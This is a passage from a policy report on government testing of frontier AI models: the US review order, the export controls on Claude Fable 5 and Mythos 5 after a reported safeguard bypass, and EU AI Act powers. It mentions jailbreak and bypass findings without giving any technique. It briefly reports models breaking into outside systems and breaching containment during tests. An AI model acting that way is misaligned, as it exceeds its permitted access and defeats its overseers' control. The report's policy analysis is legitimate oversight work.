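The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both call the system a de facto licensing regime. Both point out that the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market soon after disclaiming any licensing power. A company that sees this happen to a competitor may find it hard to refuse a polite request from the government.

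Just Security, a legal website, argues that the president could not have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But a company would have to be willing to sue, and the case could take longer than the review it challenged.

The developer of a borderline model may also have a reason not to ask whether the model is covered. Wilson Sonsini considers covered models strong candidates for export controls, which the order does not limit, so the developer might prefer to avoid an official finding that its model is dangerous.

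Companies outside the process leave larger gaps. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. Chinese developers have little reason to submit their models to the NSA. The process also suits open-weight models poorly. Early review is especially valuable for these models because nobody can recall published weights, but the order depends on the developer being able to limit the model to chosen partners first. And because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, the process would not cover a model with weak cyber abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon.

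RANE has the opposite objection, that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. A month's delay matters less if the partners use their early access to fix flaws that people using a Chinese model would soon find too, but no public record shows how much they have fixed.

The choice of partners also creates a risk of favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration granting its own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other party. The Center wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

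### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark's tasks secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to fail them, or adjust it until it scored just below the threshold. An attacker could use the tasks to learn which kinds of hacking AI already does well.

Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders also can't tell how often it gives the wrong result. Suppose a model is covered if it completes at least 30% of its attempts at a simulated attack, a figure invented here because the real threshold is classified. If the NSA makes ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20% has about a 32% chance of being covered by luck, and one with a true rate of 40% has about a 17% chance of being missed. With 100 attempts, each error would happen less than 2% of the time. The UK institute publishes the number of attempts in its cyber tests, so readers can judge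 how reliable the results are.

NIST keeps its face recognition test data secret but publishes its methods and error rates. The NSA could similarly publish the kinds of skill it measures, how often repeated tests give the same result, and how many models have passed the threshold. Naming the covered models might show thieves which ones to steal, but the companies already advertise their models' hacking skills. The argument for secrecy is weaker still for the framework, which contains rules for cooperation rather than test questions. The White House could publish it without the details of its security measures, which could help a spy.

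The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, which makes outside checks more important. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this arrangement leaves nobody with the right expertise in a position to catch errors.

The NSA may also want to use the models it reviews. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A model that can break into company networks can also break into those of foreign governments. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during the review, but the framework containing those limits is unpublished.

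### A proposal for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes to keep the classified benchmark but add a second set of experts. The Defense Department would designate some of its federally funded research centres as assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

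This would help to catch technical mistakes, though it would take some time and money. It would protect less against political pressure, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which pays for many of these centres. They would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. The public would still have to trust the centres unless they could publish at least a summary of their conclusions.

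Under the second part of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions an organisation performs. A regional power company could then check whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could cite the criterion it believed it had met. This part seems easier to adopt because the criteria need not reveal anything about the benchmark.

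### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*.

The order mainly addresses what people could do with a powerful hacking model. The accord also addresses what a model might do on its own, which became a more urgent question after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment through internal controls, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking. An independent external auditor is to check whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board is to review the auditors' reports.

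Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that some of the promises repeated things that companies already did or had committed to. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

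Trump had suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement. In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

The accord had no deadlines until the Force met the six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

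The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have standards to audit against. There is no deadline for the audits and no rule on whether anyone outside the company will see the reports. The companies also choose and presumably pay their own auditors. Companies normally do the same for financial audits, but the law decides what a financial auditor must check and who can punish a bad audit.

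### The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

At the same December meeting, officials and companies discussed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government before telling the public.

The first official notices appeared on 2 December and seemed to conflict. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. A second notice, from the NSA alone, described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both notices can be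 true if attackers can't yet exploit the weaknesses but may learn how to before organisations replace the affected systems. The difference still helped to unsettle markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the administration and the two companies then coordinated their statements to calm fears.

In their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They added that NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are not affected. Both companies had planned to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

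The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

A mathematical weakness affects every program that uses the method, so the clearinghouse could not have solved this problem with a patch, which repairs a flaw in one program. Early warning is especially valuable because each program has to switch to a new method. The companies did not say whether they had reported the weaknesses through the clearinghouse, the framework or some other channel.

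Telling the government first made sense in one respect, because it can warn many organisations at once without revealing the details. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it could have an interest in leaving a weakness unfixed. In this case it publicly urged a faster move to the new standards, which would make the weaknesses less useful for spying. The public has no comparable evidence about any findings that the companies and the government have agreed to keep secret.

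In their joint statement, the companies also say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They endorse the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports her argument, since a third developer, perhaps in another country, could do the same. Slowing the research could still reduce the number of people able to leak an attack while the old cryptography remains in use. But it would also delay the discovery of other weaknesses, and organisations can't replace a method they don't know is broken.

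## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, his administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. American and British government testers had examined the safeguards before release, but this testing gave the company little protection.

### From release to withdrawal

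Anthropic released the models on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which use it to find and fix flaws in their software. Fable 5 went to the public. Its classifiers detect risky requests on subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

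On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had already told Anthropic, and that Jassy stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies also called officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

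An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the next day the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising the letter would have this effect. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

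On 26 June Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 to be restored for a list of approved organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

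### Why the letter took effect at once

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS doesn't have to publish a rule first. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that it also doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The letter included a threat of criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic had to comply before disputing the order.

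Such letters usually concern exports to particular parties that may be involved in weapons programmes. Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter covered foreigners from every country, although one rule it cited concerns goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter also cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

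Lawyers doubted that answering a customer's prompt is an export, because the customer receives text and never the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three BIS opinions from 2009 to 2014, which companies took to mean that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the reply that a foreign company could copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, but the export rules do not treat merely potential access to a technology as releasing it.

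An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on them.

### What the testers had found

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. In the models' system card, a report on their abilities and risks, Anthropic (2026) concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

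Amazon's finding was consistent with these results. A model can resist every attempt at a universal jailbreak and still have many narrow weaknesses, and Anthropic had said it expected people to find some. The public also has far more time to look than any group of testers. If 10,000 users had each spent one hour trying to get past the safeguards, they would probably have spent at least as much time as all the testers did before the release.

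The tests could not prevent the order because nobody had agreed in advance which findings would justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company told Axios. But no agency was responsible for approving releases, so the government was not bound by its silence. The framework for voluntary reviews was not due until August. Officials had nonetheless warned the company that they would treat the launch as the executive order's first trial, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

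### The dispute over the evidence

The government's concern began with Anthropic's warnings. In April the company had said that Mythos was too good at hacking for general release, and Fable 5's safeguards now kept those abilities from the public. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily get past the safeguards, the risk was large enough that it could prompt governments to act if it came from any other technology. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level.

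Anthropic objected that the reported bypass gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

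Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless. But officials needed to know what else someone could have obtained with the same bypass, and the comparison is weaker evidence about that. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published tests that would confirm or refute this.

The two sides also disagree about what happened on 12 June. Most accounts come from anonymous sources with an interest in the outcome, who spoke to Axios, Fox Business and Politico (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026).

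| Disputed point | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass opened up | The full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 | Minor findings that other models could match |
| Chance to cooperate | Officials begged the company for hours to work with them | The government set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat |
| Anthropic's response | It dismissed the problem as isolated | It never refused to fix anything |

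Even according to the officials, Anthropic had only hours to assess the claim. Amodei asked for more time and information, and Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

### The new classifier

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how much more often.

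Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 99% figure either. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic tries to catch repeated attempts by monitoring use and keeping customers' data for 30 days. The 99% figure also covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a different one.

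Anthropic says that researchers from the US centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre does not appear to have published this finding, so Anthropic is the only public source for it. In the nearest official statement, a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The post includes no technical findings.

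A US official gave Axios a less flattering account, saying that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, but that the centre and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate and made it do more. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still have one gap that testers want closed. But if the centre thought even the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is harder to see why the government needed to remove the model from the market.

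Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating such bypasses, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. As Anthropic explains, a rating from 0 to 4 depends on four things:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily attackers can learn of it

A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, whatever its other scores. For example, a bypass that let a model find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, but would score 0 now that every scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's finding would probably score 0 too. Companies that sell models wrote the draft, so a government would have reason to check the scores itself. But with a shared scale, the two sides could at least have argued about a specific measurement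 in June.

The restrictions have since loosened a little. Anthropic designed the safeguards of the next version, Fable 5.1, to block the same risky exchanges but allow some searches for flaws in source code.

### How much the tests influenced the decision

Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the US centre's job. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had checked Amazon's findings. Any new tests must have been quick, because less than a day passed between Jassy's call with Bessent and the demand to take the models down.

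No public evidence shows that the centre recommended the order, and its only reported assessment of the old safeguards is favourable. The Center for AI Safety points out that the executive order had already divided testing among security agencies instead of giving the centre the main role. The centre had more influence over how the episode ended, because Anthropic had to satisfy both it and the NSA before the models could return.

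The NSA may have had another reason to want controls. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the agency was pushing for them before Anthropic released Fable 5. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

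Export controls are much better suited to this concern about who receives a model than to one about weak safeguards. The letter did not restrict access for Americans, even though an American criminal could use the same bypass as a foreign one.

Others saw the order as political pressure. The Defense Department had wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and in early March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time the government had applied that label to an American business. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

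Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some people in the industry saw the June order as further punishment. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* attributed the order to an old grudge of Trump's. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who had called Anthropic "woke", denied any link between the order and the earlier disputes.

The officials' explanations partly support the critics. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls, which is a judgement about the company's behaviour rather than a test result. But Bessent had helped bring Anthropic back into talks with the White House after April, and the administration soon asked OpenAI for restrictions as well. Distrust of Anthropic probably made officials act on less evidence than they would otherwise have wanted, even if it wasn't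 their main reason for acting.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June at the administration's request, though it had not received an export letter. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' names with the government. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the government had approved the partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

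On 3 July Axios reported that the wider release was still on hold. OpenAI was in daily technical talks with the government but could not see what Anthropic had discussed or agreed, so it could not use the earlier case to work out what would satisfy officials. The request delayed the general release by about two weeks, until 9 July, nearly as long as Fable 5 was offline, but there was no formal decision that OpenAI or its customers could challenge in court.

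### Voluntary testing backed by export controls

A member of the House committee asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. That order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, but a developer that stays out of the voluntary process now has to consider the risk of a letter like the one Anthropic received.

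The threat gave the government more access. Sobhan reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for future models. Lutnick can reimpose them if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, computing power, and technical staff to work alongside them.

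Export law governs what a company may send to whom. It doesn't specify how well a safeguard must work, so it gives developers and testers no standard to work to. The letter removed Fable 5 from the American market only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked nationality could have kept selling the same model, with the same weakness, to Americans. Anthropic would also have needed a licence to let British staff at the UK institute continue testing safeguards they had helped examine.

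The government needs a way to act quickly. If someone had published a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, a delay of a few days could have allowed serious attacks, and no law was designed for that emergency. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds, so every developer would know what level of ability concerns the government. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

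Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants a technically capable agency to assess each company's strongest models regularly, perhaps every quarter. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she argues that companies' eagerness to launch pressures testers to rush pre-release checks, and that a model can leak or be misused inside the company before it is released. Regular assessments might still have missed the weakness Amazon found, but an agency already familiar with the model and its safeguards would have been better able to judge the report within hours.

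## The European Union: test sites, sandboxes and a legal right of access

The European Union has a legal right to examine AI models, which neither the UK institute nor the US centre has. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents from developers, test their models and fine developers that refuse. The Commission does this through its AI Office. The EU also helps developers test their products. National authorities supervise trials in "regulatory sandboxes", and public money supports test sites on farms, in factories and in cities.

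### Powers over general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks, its developer must also evaluate and reduce those risks. The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties only on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, describes those powers.

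| Article of the AI Act | What it provides | In effect since |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | Authorities must protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data they need, and delete it afterwards | 2 August 2025 |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information | 2 August 2026 |
| 92 | The Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so, and demand access to it | 2 August 2026 |
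| 93 | The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model | 2 August 2026 |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |

The €15 million figure is the maximum fine only for developers with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

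Article 92, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, allows the Commission to evaluate a model for only two reasons. The Commission may check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the documents it demanded from the developer were insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

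### What the Commission can ask to see

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed terms of access. The Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. It can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have.

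The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would find it hard to justify demanding a model's weights if ordinary queries could answer its question. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

The Commission can also order a developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. A secure enclave deals with the same problem through special hardware, whereas an order requires the Commission to trust that the developer has obeyed.

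If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, and check that they can protect the developer's secrets. The first condition could complicate appointments, because many of the people who know frontier models best learned about them by working with developers. The regulation does not automatically exclude such people, but the developer under evaluation can object to an expert it considers unsuitable.

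In an emergency, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market without first opening formal proceedings. It needs urgent grounds, such as a risk of serious damage to health, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. By contrast, the US Commerce Department gave no reasons when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the Commission's file.

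### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models but doesn't specify how. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A developer that doesn't sign it has to show the Commission that it complies by other means.

Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They must give these evaluators enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the test inputs and outputs without permission. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one already properly assessed, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

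After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

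The developer chooses the evaluator and will often pay it, so the value of the promise depends on what counts as independent. The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators on skill and independence. The AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Some experts wanted clearer criteria for financial and management independence, and the AI Office says its views may still change.

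### Sandboxes and the reuse of personal data

The Code concerns the largest models. For other AI systems, Article 57 of the Act requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or with other countries. In a sandbox, a developer builds and tests a system for a limited time before it goes on sale, following a plan agreed with a national authority. The authority advises the developer, watches for risks and can stop the trial if they can't be reduced.

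At the end, the authority writes a report on what the developer did and learned. The developer can use it as evidence that the system complies with the Act. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from fines under the Act, though it must still pay for any harm it causes others.

In a sandbox, a developer can sometimes test a system on personal data collected for another purpose. Article 59 provides the legal basis, so the developer does not need each person's consent. The system must serve a substantial public interest in a listed field, such as public health, transport safety, energy or public services.

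Suppose a city wants to test software that controls traffic lights and detects pedestrians, using years of street recordings it made for security. The developer may use the recordings only if it needs them to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and anonymised or artificial recordings would not be enough. It must keep them in a separate, protected environment, log how it uses them and delete them when the trial ends. It may not share personal data created in the trial outside the sandbox. Nobody may use the trial to make a decision about a person in the recordings, such as fining someone for crossing on a red light. The authority publishes a short summary of the project.

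These conditions are much more specific than the general permissions behind the face recognition tests and the British chest scan database. Their effect depends heavily on how strictly authorities judge whether artificial data would be good enough. Real recordings will nearly always be somewhat better, and the developer knows more than the authority about how much better.

Member states compared their experience with sandboxes at a meeting in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The delay to the high-risk rules may reduce interest in sandboxes for now, since a report that helps to prove compliance is less urgent when the rules won't apply for another year.

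### Test sites

A sandbox offers a developer supervision and legal protection, but the developer may also need somewhere to test its product. In January 2023 the EU and its member states began funding four networks of Testing and Experimentation Facilities, one each for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities, with more than €220 million over five years. A company could, for example, test a weeding robot on a working farm and count the crop plants it destroys.

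Such a test covers factors that a hidden set of photographs can't, including the weather and the machine's sensors and operators. Under the Act, authorities should direct sandbox participants, especially small companies, to these facilities where relevant. But the developer is the facility's customer, so the test is a service rather than an inspection. These sites also do little to assess frontier models, which developers can test without a physical site.

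### The first demands for information

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had sent questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

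A second set of demands concerned the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The Commission's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, contributed some of the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the two companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what they changed as a result. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

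By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". There has been no public sign that the Commission has used its power to demand access to a model.

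### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish the companies for them. If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers are weakest at the stage when the UK institute does most of its work.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument seems strongest where a company was already selling the model involved, or a closely related one, because it then had a duty to assess the risks of the model it was selling.

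The exemption also doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. But a model that escapes from a simulation and attacks a real company doesn't fit that definition well.

The Commission may have a similar problem with models that only a few organisations can use. Its powers apply to models on the EU market, and a developer that gives a model only to American partners may not have put it on that market.

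### Access to Mythos 5

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained access to Mythos 5, but the AI Office did not. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model. A Commission spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", which suggests that the access was voluntary, although the Commission had been able to demand it for more than five weeks.

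By then, selected partners had been using Mythos 5 for three months. The US export controls explain less than three weeks of the delay. Mythos 5.1 was already out, so ENISA was testing an older model. OpenAI was quicker to give access, and ENISA already had GPT-6 Astra, which had come out about two weeks earlier. ENISA does not appear to have published results for either model.

### The shortage of specialists

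Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. The think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staff and budget inadequate and wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare.

In May 2025 the AI Office also invited bids from outside contractors for work worth €9 million in total, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six parts. Five cover particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth provides software for testing AI agents. The contractors are to build new tests that only the Commission can use, which would give it hidden test sets like NIST's.

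FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio and SaferAI as the main partners. It says the three organisations will spend three years working out how an attacker might use AI, designing tests for those scenarios and assessing frontier models. FAR.AI will also help another contractor test for harmful manipulation.

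If all six contracts last three years, together they will cost about €3 million a year, a small fraction of the UK institute's budget. The EU appears to spend much less on testing than the UK, although this comparison leaves out the AI Office's own staff.

### A legal right compared with voluntary access

A legal right is most useful when a company stops cooperating. The UK institute could only ask for access when it missed the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, whereas the AI Office could demand more from OpenAI and Anthropic when it found their documents inadequate. The companies risked a fine if they refused or gave misleading answers.

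Judging by what each side has published, though, the UK institute has so far learned more about how frontier models behave. The Commission has only developers' written answers to work from, and those answers are limited by how well each developer understands its own models. Pour Demain and two other campaign groups make a related complaint in an open letter. As Uuk summarises it, the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and the EU needs the capacity to check them.

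More powers would not solve this, because a frontier model's weights are of little use to an office without people who can study them. An evaluation that takes months may also describe a model the developer has already replaced. Anthropic, for example, released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026.

The Commission's power to impose fines may also make companies less open. A developer that shows the UK institute a weakness can expect help fixing it, but one that shows it to the Commission may be supplying evidence against itself. But a company may be more willing to cooperate voluntarily if it knows the Commission can compel it.

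The Commission could combine the two approaches by letting specialists work with developers informally and keeping its legal powers for cases where a developer refuses. Those powers would give it some protection if the White House again asked American companies to withhold models from foreign testers, although a company could still respond by delaying the model's release in Europe.

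## Singapore's assurance pilot: pairing companies with testers

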